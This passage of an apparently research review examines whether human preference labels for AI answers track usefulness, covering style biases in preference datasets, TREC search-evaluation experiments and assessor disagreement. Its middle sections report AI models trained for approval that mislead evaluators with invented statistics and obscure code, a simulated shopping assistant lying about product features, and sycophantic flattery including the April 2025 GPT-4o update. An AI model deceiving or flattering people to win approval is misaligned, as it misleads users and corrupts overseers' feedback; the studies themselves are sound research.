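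Direct, on-topic answers did well in every dataset, and so did structured formatting. In Community Alignment, being direct and on topic raised an answer's chance of winning by 36 percentage points, and using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48. Most other preferences were specific to a dataset. Jokes helped on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt in Anthropic's data. An informal tone helped on Arena but was the feature that PRISM's participants disliked most. Refusing had the strongest effect on Arena. It lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, often when the other answer complied with a harmful request.

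In Anthropic's data, an answer was 7 percentage points more likely to be preferred if it gave advice directly instead of asking a clarifying question. This may be because annotators who had invented their questions had no real details to add.

Some of the differences come from the answers annotators choose between, since they can't show a preference for a feature that never varies within a pair. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the topic. Community Alignment's answers came from one model that had to write four answers with diverse values, so they differed more in content.

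The effect of a feature also depends on the prompts. Answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points in Community Alignment, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. The annotators were probably penalising irrelevance, but a reward model trained on their labels could learn to penalise sustainability even when someone asks about it.

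In the audit of Anthropic's data by Obi and colleagues, two thirds of items concerned seeking information or knowledge, 9.5 percent duty and accountability, 6.1 percent empathy and helpfulness, 5.9 percent well-being and peace, and 3.1 percent justice and rights. The audit covered both chosen and rejected replies, so these shares describe what the conversations contain, not which values people preferred. Since most items are about seeking information, any weight fitted to the whole dataset probably reflects mostly how people judge replies to such requests. The same people might weigh warmth quite differently in a conversation about a bereavement.

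### Is a preference for style a bias?

Presentation can be part of what makes an answer useful. Searchers in Jiang, He and Allan's study felt more successful when they found a page that was easy to follow. If the woman with the sore back gets a reply that begins with a bold line telling her not to take ibuprofen with her tablets, she is better off than if the same sentence comes in the sixth paragraph of an essay. LMSYS described its adjustment as a way to separate style from substance, which suggests that a vote for style is a kind of error, but adjusting for bold text would take away some of the credit that this reply deserves.

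People also don't seem to reward length blindly. In *Search Arena*, length mattered less than half as much for factual questions as for other requests. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length only until answers began to repeat themselves. In HelpSteer2, however, verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness, perhaps because the annotators' training taught them to ignore length or because the extra words didn't help.

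Formatting can help or harm, because it makes both correct and wrong answers easier to follow. Putting "You'll be fine" in bold at the top of the reassuring reply would make the woman more likely to take the ibuprofen. A model with one weight for bold text averages over its effects in correct and wrong answers. To separate them, the model would need another term for bold text in correct answers, which requires reliable information about which answers are correct.

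The argument that style makes an answer more useful is much weaker for a confident tone. Confidence would help readers if it showed them which answers to trust, but in Hosking and colleagues' experiment the assertive answers were wrong most often. Irrelevant citations are also hard to defend, since a reader can't use them to check the claim. The case for rewarding length and formatting is more mixed. A ranking that doesn't adjust for them probably rewards some padding, but removing their whole effect probably penalises some good explanations.

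### Telling a real benefit from a superficial cue

To learn how much of a preference for style is justified, researchers would need randomised trials rather than more votes of the same kind. They would have to change one feature, keep the content the same, and assign the versions at random. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run such trials of length and formatting. These would show whether a feature causes people to choose an answer, but to show whether the preference is justified, they would also have to measure what readers can do with the answer.

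For example, researchers could write both the correct warning about ibuprofen and the false reassurance in two versions, one plain and one with headings and bold text. One group of volunteers would each read a single version, decide whether a fictional patient should take the drug, and learn the correct answer afterwards. A second group would choose between the plain and formatted versions. If the second group preferred the formatted warning, the formatting would be a real benefit if it also helped the first group understand the warning faster or decide correctly more often, and a superficial cue if it did neither. If formatting also made more people believe the false reassurance, its overall value would depend on how often the model is right.

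Researchers could also test this by making citations easier to check, showing some voters the cited passages and others only the links. If irrelevant citations stopped helping an answer win once voters could see the passages, voters had probably been treating them as a sign of credibility. If the citations still helped, voters might value them for some other reason, such as further reading.

Miroyan and colleagues compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on the general version of Chatbot Arena. They removed the citations from the search version's answers so that these wouldn't influence the vote. Across 544 comparisons, neither version had a significant lead. For factual questions, though, people still preferred the version with search, probably because it gave more precise figures, dates and names. Citations therefore can't explain the whole appeal of search. But precise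 figures can also impress people, and the voters may not have checked whether they were right.

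## Are people better off with the answers they prefer?

People are often better off with the answers they prefer, but not reliably. Preference tends to be a good guide when people can check an answer and soon find out whether it worked. It is a poorer guide when an answer is hard to check, when its consequences come later, or when it is pleasant to hear. Testing this requires measuring an outcome that doesn't depend on the person's opinion of the answer, such as how many facts they found or whether their program ran.

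### Do better search results help people find more?

Search researchers faced an earlier version of this question because batch evaluation scores systems on a test collection without anyone actually searching. In *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000) asked whether a system that scores higher in batch evaluation also helps real searchers.

They first looked for a large improvement. On topics from earlier years of TREC, Okapi, a method of weighting search terms, raised average precision by 81 percent over an older method, from 0.21 to 0.39. Average precision is the mean of the precision at the rank of each relevant document, counting zero for each relevant document the system misses. If a topic has two relevant documents and a system ranks them first and fourth, precision is 1 at rank one and 0.5 at rank four, so average precision is 0.75.

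Twelve librarians and 12 graduate students then searched six new topics, three with each method. For each topic, they had 20 minutes to find as many examples as they could, such as countries that import Cuban sugar. The documents they saved covered 39 percent of the known examples with Okapi and 33 percent with the older method. The difference was not statistically significant, and all of it came from the sugar topic.

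This is weaker evidence against batch evaluation than it seems. When Hersh and colleagues scored both methods on the six new topics, Okapi's advantage in average precision shrank to 17.6 percent, almost the same as the searchers' gain of 18.2 percent. An experiment with 24 people and six topics could easily miss a real effect of that size. However, the two gains fell on different topics. Okapi more than quadrupled average precision on the topic about countries with declining birth rates, but searchers did no better with it there. It scored lower than the older method on two other topics without making searchers do worse.

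Hersh and colleagues looked for other signs of a successful search. People who thought a search was easy, or felt confident that they had found everything, tended to find more. Satisfaction with the results did not significantly predict how much people found. People who said they knew the topic found less, perhaps because they searched less thoroughly.

In 2001 Turpin and Hersh tried a different task, in which 24 people looked up answers to factual questions. One system had an average precision of 0.35 and the other 0.27, but people answered about as many questions correctly with either. Smith and Kantor (2008) point out in *User Adaptation* that users of the weaker system made up for it by entering three times as many queries.

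Smith and Kantor tested this kind of compensation by giving some people worse Google results. Their 36 participants each searched for 12 topics, with a $40 prize for whoever found the most good sources and the fewest bad ones. During the middle four searches, one group saw only results from rank 300 onwards, a second saw results from various ranks, mostly low ones, and a third saw normal results. The groups with worse results were as successful as the group with normal ones. They changed how they searched, and the group that saw only results from rank 300 onwards did not take significantly longer. So an outcome such as "sources found" can fail to show a real difference between systems, because people make up for a poor one with extra work.

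### The metric has to match the task

Turpin and Scholer (2006) built the result lists themselves, with average precision ranging from 0.55 to 0.95. Thirty people used them to search for 50 topics. Better lists didn't help anyone find a first relevant document faster, and they only slightly increased the number of relevant documents people found in five minutes.

The same two researchers later suspected they had chosen the wrong metric. Average precision measures how well a system retrieves all the relevant documents, but someone who needs only one cares mostly about the top of the list. In *Metric and Relevance Mismatch in Retrieval Evaluation*, Scholer and Turpin (2009) varied only the first result. They asked 37 students to imagine that their boss urgently needed information, and timed how long each took to save one useful page. The median was 90 seconds when the first result was irrelevant,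 81 when it was relevant and 70 when it was highly relevant. The difference between irrelevant and relevant was only weakly significant, which suggests that documents just above TREC's low threshold for relevance are of little use to someone in a hurry.

About half the students were what Scholer and Turpin call generous, meaning that they accepted irrelevant documents more than half the time. A better first result saved these students only about 3 seconds, compared with 15 or 16 for the others. Speed is a doubtful measure of benefit here, because a generous student can finish quickly by accepting a page that a NIST assessor judged irrelevant.

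Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues (2008) found a clearer benefit in *The Good and the Bad System*, which Sirotkin cited on satisfaction. No search engine is best on every topic, so they ran 56 topics through three engines and picked the highest and lowest scorer for each. Fifty-six students then searched for eight topics each, half with the good engine and half with the bad, and had seven minutes per topic to save as many relevant documents as they could. The table gives the averages, with the bad engine first.

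| Topics | Average precision | Relevant documents saved | Satisfaction (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 0.05 → 0.20 | 2.21 → 3.37 | 2.04 → 2.34 |
| The 14 with the largest absolute gap | 0.05 → 0.47 | 3.16 → 5.00 | 2.21 → 2.35 (not significant) |
| The 14 with the smallest relative gap | 0.11 → 0.14 | 2.32 → 2.50 (not significant) | 1.97 → 2.27 (not significant) |

The last row helps explain the earlier failures to detect a benefit. Turpin and Hersh had compared systems whose scores differed by about 30 percent, and Al-Maskari and colleagues couldn't detect a benefit from a difference of that size either.

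The middle row matters more for preference labels because students saved nearly 60 percent more relevant documents with the good engine but were hardly any more satisfied. No student saw both engines' results for the same topic, so a student with the bad engine had no way of knowing what was missing.

One weakness of the experiment is that it used the same TREC judgments to determine which engine was good and which saved documents counted. When Al-Maskari and colleagues counted everything the students saved, the good engine still led over all 56 topics, by 5.31 to 3.96, but the difference disappeared in the sets of 14 topics.

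*Human performance and retrieval precision revisited* (Smucker and Jethani, 2010) found a strong relationship between precision and human performance when the task was tightly controlled and the interface limited what people could do. This fits Smith and Kantor's result, since bad results affect people more when they can't easily work around them. Smucker and Jethani also found that people judge documents differently depending on how good the rest of the list is, which can hide part of the gain from higher precision.

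The searchers in these experiments could usually try another result or another query. Someone who trusts a chatbot's single reply may stop there, and so has less chance to make up for a bad one.

### Counting what people use

Finding documents is only a step towards using them. In *Modeling the usefulness of search results as measured by information use*, Vakkari, Völske and colleagues (2019) analysed records of hired writers who had searched the web and written 150 long essays, with permission to reuse text from the pages they found. They measured a page's usefulness by how much of its text ended up in the essay.

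This measure doesn't rely on ratings, so generous scoring can't inflate it. But it misses pages that helped in other ways. A page scores zero, for example, if a writer learns from it that a popular claim is false and so leaves the claim out of the essay.

People can also be mistaken to use an answer. If the woman with the sore back reads the reassuring reply and takes the ibuprofen, she has fully used the answer, even if that was a mistake. To learn whether using something helped, somebody has to judge the result. For an essay, that means checking whether it is good.

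### Training for approval can make errors more convincing

The most direct test for AI answers compares what people approve of with what is correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with human feedback and had people judge the models' answers from before and after training.

In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgments.

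Wen and colleagues used three rewards. For the reading questions, they trained one reward model on Chatbot Arena votes and another on people's judgments of similar arguments. They had too little human data for programming, so they designed the third reward to imitate evaluators. In a pilot study, evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' judgments, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

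| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. In the middle row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than chance.

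The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. The original model often argued for one answer and then defended the other, so evaluators could tell something was wrong. The trained model kept its argument consistent and invented more convincing evidence. In one case it made up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so students had to rely on their own tests, and many faulty programs passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but its code was clearer, so the mistake was easy to find.

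Wen and colleagues checked other explanations. Evaluators spent as much time on the trained model's answers as on the original's, or slightly more. Most evaluators got worse, so a few gullible ones can't account for the averages. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, the answers improved, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. The same kind of training worked when the reward was accurate, so the flaw seems to lie in the reward.

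The time limit may have made the result worse than it would be elsewhere. Nobody can read nearly 4,000 words carefully in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards, and developers now use mostly automated tests to train models to program. However, most people who vote on a chatbot's answers have no source passage to check and get no bonus for being right.

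### Programmers' preferences and their speed

Preference ought to be a better guide in programming, where people soon find out whether a suggestion works. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 participants, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short programming tasks as they could. Some had no AI help. The others used one of several models through either autocomplete, which suggests code as they type, or a chat window.

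The researchers measured preference by how often people accepted suggestions or copied code from the chat, and by a rating of the assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 10 at the end. They measured benefit by the time people took and the number of tasks they completed. People without AI took about 400 seconds per task. Three of the model types appeared in both forms:

| Model | Change in time per task | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating |
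|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 5.1 |

GPT-3.5 was the most popular of the three models, and people worked fastest with it. The larger CodeLlama was the least popular, although people who used it worked faster than those who used the smaller one. Some of the reasons had little to do with the quality of its code. In the chat version, it took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others, and participants complained about the delay even though it didn't significantly slow their work. In the autocomplete version, more than half the comments mentioned suggestions that ignored the surrounding code.

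People also rated chat as significantly more helpful than autocomplete, although they performed about as well with either. They gave GPT-4o, which was available only as a chat assistant, the highest rating (6.9, against 6.3 for GPT-3.5 chat), but it didn't make them significantly faster than GPT-3.5 did.

The mismatch between the two CodeLlamas is suggestive at best. The difference between 5 and 9 percent and the larger model's 64-second saving could both be due to chance. Each participant used only one assistant, so these are differences between groups, and nobody compared the two models directly. No assistant significantly increased the number of tasks people completed, possibly because 35 minutes was too short.

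Whether programmers kept the code matched time savings better than whether they accepted it. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted code was still in the program 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama survived more often than those from the smaller CodeLlama, which matches the time savings. Programmers often accept a suggestion to get a better look at it, then delete it, so checking up to a minute later excludes some acceptances that didn't show the code was useful.

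### Rating an answer before its consequences

The consequences of advice may come days or years after the answer. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the ratings people would give right after a conversation with those they would give once they had seen the outcome.

In their main setting, a customer asks a chatbot to recommend one of three products. The chatbot can see every feature, but the customer can't. The customer's true benefit, or utility, is 0 if they buy nothing and −1 if they buy something that lacks the feature they need. If the product has that feature, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

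Suppose the customer wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. An honest chatbot admits this, and the customer buys nothing, for a utility of 0. A dishonest one claims that the cheapest has 8K, and the customer is 90 percent sure this is true. The customer expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8, from buying it, but the actual utility will be −1.

If the customer rates the conversation immediately, the lie scores 0.8 and the honest answer scores 0. If the customer rates it after plugging in the television, the lie scores −1 and the honest answer still scores 0. According to Liang and colleagues, an immediate rating depends on the customer's prediction, which the chatbot can influence by what it says, even though it can't change whether the television has 8K.

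Researchers trained small models on thousands of comparisons, using ratings given either immediately or after the customer learned how the purchase turned out. A larger language model played the customer. Training on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction, but true utility fell below zero, meaning the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. One model trained this way told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on the later ratings raised both satisfaction and utility.

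The simulation exaggerates the danger in one respect, because the customer can't look up a television's resolution elsewhere. But training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice. When Liang and colleagues tested their models on real people, participants did better and were more satisfied with the model trained on hindsight ratings. Honest advice can therefore be popular, at least with people who see how it turns out. Whether developers could collect such ratings on a large scale is a separate question.

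### Flattering advice

Some answers please people even when there is nothing factual to check. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) studied advice about conflicts with other people. In one experiment participants considered a hypothetical conflict, and in another they chatted live with a model about one of their own. Some got a sycophantic model that took their side, and others got one that didn't.

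People who received the sycophantic model's answers were less willing to repair the relationship, by 28 percent in the hypothetical experiment and 10 percent in the live one. They also rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. The sycophantic replies contained fewer references to the other person and less about that person's perspective, which may be why participants felt less need to make amends.

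This comes close to showing directly that people can prefer advice that leaves them worse off, but it leaves two gaps. Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they were willing to do and didn't check whether they later apologised. Repairing a relationship also isn't always the right choice, since some people are in the right and some relationships are better left alone, so a model that urged everyone to apologise would score well on this measure while giving some people terrible advice.

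Even so, if the conflict was partly the user's fault, the user gave the higher rating to the wrong answer. Unlike the customer with the television, the user may never find out, because a friend who stops calling doesn't usually explain that the chatbot's advice was the reason.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's users encountered a version of this problem on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, after users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

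In its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI said that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

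The checks before the release had the same flaw. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results from users. Comparing two versions of a model by how much people like them can't show when people prefer the worse one.

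OpenAI's experience suggests that many thumbs ratings record an immediate reaction, even though users could try the advice before rating it. But the company changed several things at once, so its accounts don't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings. The accounts also don't measure whether the people who received the flattering answers were worse off.

### When is preference a good guide?

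Preference is the best guide when the person can easily test the answer. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can paste it in, check the total and then say which of two formulas was better. Their label may still reflect irritation with a slow reply, as labels probably did for CodeLlama, but people will rarely prefer a formula that doesn't work. Preference is also a fair guide when the person mainly needs peace of mind.

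Advice on choosing a pension is at the other extreme. The customer can't easily check it, may not see the results for 30 years, and would rather hear that they are already saving enough. The ibuprofen question has the same difficulties over a shorter time. One of these difficulties alone may do less harm. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment, for example, couldn't look anything up, but they had no stake in the misconceptions and usually chose the correction.

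How well people judge answers also depends on how the answers were produced. Without training for approval, a convincing answer may be a reasonable sign of a correct one, because a writer who understands the subject finds it easier to be convincing. Training for approval weakens that sign because it can make answers convincing for other reasons. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the same pool of evaluators judged answers less accurately after such training, although the questions hadn't changed. A study of how well people judge today's answers could therefore overestimate how well they will judge answers from a model trained on those judgments.

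None of these experiments gives people the answer they rejected. A more direct test would have people with a real problem choose between two replies, then randomly assign them one of the two and follow up after they had acted on it. If those who got their preferred reply did no better than the rest, developers could not use those preferences to judge usefulness. For medical questions, such a trial would need to exclude dangerous replies like the reassurance, so it would leave out the cases where relying on preference is likely to do the most harm.

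## Why can search engines be compared although assessors disagree?

Two assessors who judge the same documents often disagree about which are relevant, but a test collection usually ranks search systems in much the same order whichever assessor's judgments are used. Disagreements that matter a lot on one query tend to cancel out over dozens of queries, as long as they don't consistently favour the same system. They may cancel out less reliably for some recent systems built on language models.

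### Two assessors and one query

Suppose assessors A and B judge ten documents for the TREC topic on black bear attacks. Both accept documents 1, 2 and 3. A also accepts document 4, a short news item that B finds too thin, and B also accepts documents 5, 6 and 7, which are about grizzlies. Both reject the other three. The overlap is the number of documents that both accept divided by the number that at least one accepts, which is 3/7, or 0.43.

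Three search systems each return five of the documents:

| System | Documents returned | Precision, judged by A | Precision, judged by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Y | 1, 3, 8, 9, 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Z | 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

System Z ranks last under A's judgments and first under B's. The two rankings agree only that X beats Y, so Kendall's tau is (1 − 2) / 3, or −0.33. This query therefore gives no sound basis for choosing a search engine.

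Real assessors disagree about as much as A and B do. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) lists an overlap of 0.30 for an early experiment by Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton and 0.49 for one that Robert Burgin published in 1992. Despite the low overlap, Lesk and Salton (*Relevance assessments and retrieval system evaluation*, 1969) found that changing the assessments made no significant difference to average precision or average recall (the share of all relevant documents that a system finds).

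Ellen Voorhees of NIST reported the best-known experiment in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000). She used topics from TREC-4, the fourth year of the conference, which two more assessors had judged again. Their overlaps with the original assessor were 0.42 and 0.49. For TREC-6, she compared NIST's judgments with those of a team from the University of Waterloo, and the overlap was 0.33.

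The TREC-4 figures overstate how much the assessors agreed. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*, a 2012 paper that reused Voorhees's data, points out that the new assessors saw only a sample of the documents. On average, the sample included 91 percent of the documents the original assessor had accepted but only 14 percent of those the original assessor had rejected, so the new assessors had few chances to accept a document that the original assessor had rejected. The paper estimates that the overlaps would have been about 0.30 and 0.35 if everyone had judged every document.

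The same researchers noted that nobody knew how much disagreement came from inattention, different ideas of relevance or different thresholds. Thresholds certainly vary. In the TREC-4 data, one set of extra assessors accepted about 17 more documents per topic as relevant than the other. Some disagreements are mistakes. When teams in TREC's legal track appealed against judgments, most of the errors were clear failures to follow the guidelines, although teams appealed only when they thought the mistake was beyond argument.

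### How Voorhees tested the rankings

Harter (1996), in *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, called for rigorous tests of when disagreement affects measures of retrieval. Voorhees ran such tests and published them under almost the same title. *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, a set of her lecture slides, summarises her reply to the critics, which was that test collections are meant for comparing systems. Disagreement between assessors therefore matters only if it changes the comparison.

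The main experiment had four steps:

1. For each of 48 TREC-4 topics, Voorhees took three sets of judgments, one from the assessor who had written the topic and two from other people. According to NIST, 14 assessors took part altogether.
2. She picked one of the three assessors at random for each topic and combined the chosen judgments into a complete set for all 48. There are 3^48 possible combinations, or about 80 sextillion, so she used a sample.
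3. With each combined set, she scored every system by mean average precision, which is its average precision averaged over the topics, and ranked the systems.
4. She calculated Kendall's tau between the rankings.

The mean tau was 0.938, according to both NIST's slides on the experiment and the 2012 paper. The 33 TREC-4 systems that searched the full collection form 528 pairs, so two typical rankings would put about 16 pairs in opposite orders. Parry and colleagues give a lower figure for Voorhees, 0.890, which would mean about 29 pairs. Their table doesn't show which experiment that figure comes from, but it may be the one with the Waterloo judgments. Either way, the rankings were far more alike than an overlap of 0.4 would suggest.

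Voorhees got similar results with other sets of queries, other metrics and other groups of assessors. She also combined the assessors' opinions in two ways, counting a document as relevant if any assessor had accepted it or only if all three had. The systems still ranked in nearly the same order.

The random mixing makes the test slightly easier to pass. Two randomly mixed sets use the same assessor for about a third of the topics, and on those topics the judgments are identical. Using a different assessor for every topic would be a harder test.

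### Why averaging over queries helps

A new assessor changes both systems' scores on a query, but this can affect their order only if the difference between the scores changes. Suppose X leads Z by an average of 0.05 over a set of queries. Replacing the assessor raises the difference on some queries and lowers it on others, and these changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. On a single query, the change is usually larger than X's average lead.

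If the movements are independent, many of them cancel out. The standard deviation of their average over n queries is 0.15 / √n, which is 0.15 for one query and about 0.02 for 48. The first two columns of results in the table show how likely the new assessors are to put Z ahead for different sizes of X's original lead. In the last column, X's lead is 0.05 again, but the new assessors also tend to favour Z by 0.06 on every query.

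| Queries | X led by 0.05 | X led by 0.01 | X led by 0.05, but new assessors favour Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 47% | 53% |
| 10 | 15% | 42% | 58% |
| 48 | 1% | 32% | 68% |

With 48 queries, random disagreement between assessors is fairly unlikely to reverse a lead of 0.05 but may well reverse a lead of 0.01. Tau can be high even if quite a few nearly equal systems swap places, because most pairs in a TREC track are further apart. Different assessors would be unlikely to erase a much larger gain, such as the rough doubling of average retrieval effectiveness that Harman and Buckley (2009) report for TREC's first seven years. With a gain of that size, a search that had found three good documents in the top ten would find six.

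In the last column, more queries make the wrong result *more* likely, because averaging removes only the disagreement that varies from query to query, not a consistent tilt towards one system. For example, if Z is good at finding documents on neighbouring subjects and all the new assessors accept them, Z will gain on every topic. Spreading the topics over many people, as NIST did with its 14 assessors, helps by limiting each person's habits to a few topics, but it doesn't remove a habit they all share.

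Some evidence suggests that disagreement depends partly on the systems. In the 2012 paper, the chance of a second assessor disagreeing about a document depended strongly on how high the search systems had ranked it. The researchers then simulated new assessors in two ways, by changing judgments at a fixed rate or at a rate that depended on a document's position in the systems' lists. System rankings were less stable with the second method, even though it predicted the systems' actual scores more accurately. The researchers suspected that their measure of position partly reflected which systems resembled one another, so the simulation may exaggerate the instability.

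Lenient assessors may disrupt a ranking of systems more than strict ones do. In another simulation that the 2012 paper describes, "conservative" assessors left the ranking stable while "liberal" ones disrupted it, presumably because a liberal assessor gives credit for many poor documents, including some that only weak systems return.

The choice of assessor also matters more when people help to produce the results. In TREC's legal track, teams searched for documents that one side in a lawsuit would have to hand over to the other, and some teams had people judge many documents during the search. Correcting the official assessors' errors changed the teams' relative scores considerably. A team whose reviewers read the request the same way as the official assessor had an advantage unrelated to its software, which would apply to every document those reviewers judged.

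Even when all these conditions hold, they make only the comparison between systems reliable. Voorhees stressed that a system's absolute score changes with the assessor and means little alone. A stable ranking also doesn't show that the assessors' judgments are valid. Disagreement may still be a problem for reward models, which learn from labels instead of averaging them into a score.

### A repeat with shorter queries and four grades

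Voorhees's assessors judged whole documents as relevant or not. Many newer collections have short passages, four grades of relevance and queries without a description of what the searcher wanted. Parry and colleagues therefore repeated her experiment on the 43 queries of the passage task in the TREC 2019 deep learning track.

The researchers recruited eight academics who work on information retrieval and assigned two of them to each query. The annotators judged every passage that NIST's assessor had considered at least related to the query and a sample of those the assessor had rejected, making about 1,125 judgments each on average. They had the original definitions of the grades but didn't see the original judgments. They could look up unfamiliar subjects with a search engine that the researchers had chosen to keep the annotators from coming across NIST's answers online.

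The overlap was only 0.15. This isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figures, partly because annotators now had to agree on one of four grades. When the researchers merged the grades into relevant and irrelevant, the overlap for different groups of annotators was between 0.45 and 0.48, close to what Voorhees had found. Much of the apparent decline in agreement therefore comes from the finer scale. In a pilot study, annotators had trouble telling a relevant passage from a highly relevant one.

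The two new annotators for a query matched each other more often than they matched the original assessor. The overlap between the two on exact grades ranged from 0.42 to 0.63 across the four groups of queries. The kappas were low, at 0.19 to 0.27, so much of this agreement could be due to chance. The new annotators also had the same profession and instructions, which may have led them to read queries in similar ways.

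Some disagreements arose from how the annotators interpreted the query. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one annotator imagined someone who wanted to know how the condition would affect a brother or sister. The other imagined a reader with medical knowledge who needed only the specific types, and rejected nearly everything. For a query asking whether Charles de Gaulle airport is in the main part of Paris, both annotators wanted distances or travel times, but one gave partial credit for information about the journey's cost, and the other required some statement of where the airport was.

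Other disagreements came from the passages. Some passages about goldfish called the fish only "it" or "they", because the name had appeared earlier on the page. An annotator who assumed such a passage was about goldfish could give it the top grade, while one who judged the text alone would give it the lowest. Annotators from outside the United States also found queries about American subjects difficult.

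### Do written descriptions make assessors agree?

TREC's older topics came with a narrative, like the paragraph about wildlife officials in the black bear topic. A narrative could state whether the person asking about dysarthria was the sibling or the medical reader, so narratives probably reduce disagreement among assessors.

Parry and colleagues tested this on three queries with originally low, middling and high agreement. They wrote two narratives for each query, gave each narrative to half the annotators, and had both groups judge the same passages. They concluded that a fixed narrative reduces ambiguity, because kappa was 24 percent higher in one group and 46 percent higher in the other for the middling-agreement query than for the low-agreement one.

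That comparison doesn't support the conclusion very well. Both queries had narratives, and the researchers had chosen the second because people already agreed about it more. To measure the effect of narratives, they would have needed to compare agreement on the same query with and without a narrative. The data better support their other suggestion, that disagreement comes mainly from the ambiguity of the query's own wording, whichever narrative annotators read.

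The 2012 paper mentions an experiment in which more detailed instructions did not reduce assessors' errors. A narrative can still reduce uncertainty about what the person wanted, but it won't make a tired assessor read more carefully, and assessors can interpret the narrative differently.

### The ranking survived, with exceptions

Despite the low agreement, the systems' order changed little. When Parry and colleagues mixed the original and new judgments at random, as Voorhees had done, the mean tau with the official ranking was 0.897. It was 0.879 when they used only the new annotators' judgments, which is a stricter test because it excludes all the original judgments.

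Most scores fell because the new annotators often graded a passage lower than NIST's assessor had. A fall in one system's score therefore suggests a problem only if other systems' scores fall less.

Older lexical systems, which match words, mostly kept their places. The larger movements were among systems that use language models to rank passages. GPT-4o lost a significant number of places when it reordered results from BM25, a standard word-matching method, but was steadier when it reordered results from ColBERT, a neural search model. Systems trained to imitate a large language model's rankings, a technique called distillation, also moved more than most.

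Parry and colleagues worry that some of these systems have adapted to the original assessors' opinions. This can happen even if nobody trains a system on the test judgments, because researchers try out many designs, publish those that score well on the 2019 collection, and use the best systems to train new ones. If a NIST assessor read a query in an unusual way, designs that suit this reading will score better and have more influence on later systems. After several years, a family of systems could share one person's interpretation, which would be a consistent bias that averaging can't remove.

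The evidence for this is suggestive but mixed. RankZephyr, a system distilled from OpenAI's models, often gained places under the new judgments, as did several smaller modern systems. Parry and colleagues also think GPT-4o probably lost places because it is sensitive to the order in which it receives the passages, which would be a weakness of the ranking method rather than a sign of overfitting. One repetition with 43 queries isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

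### How much higher can scores go?

Parry and colleagues also treated their annotators as a search engine. They sorted the passages for each query by the new annotators' grades and scored the list with NIST's original judgments. When they averaged the two annotators' grades, the list's nDCG over the first ten results was 0.81. The annotators had read the passages, so the score fell short of 1 because they disagreed with the original assessor. They may have interpreted the query differently, or either side may have made a mistake.

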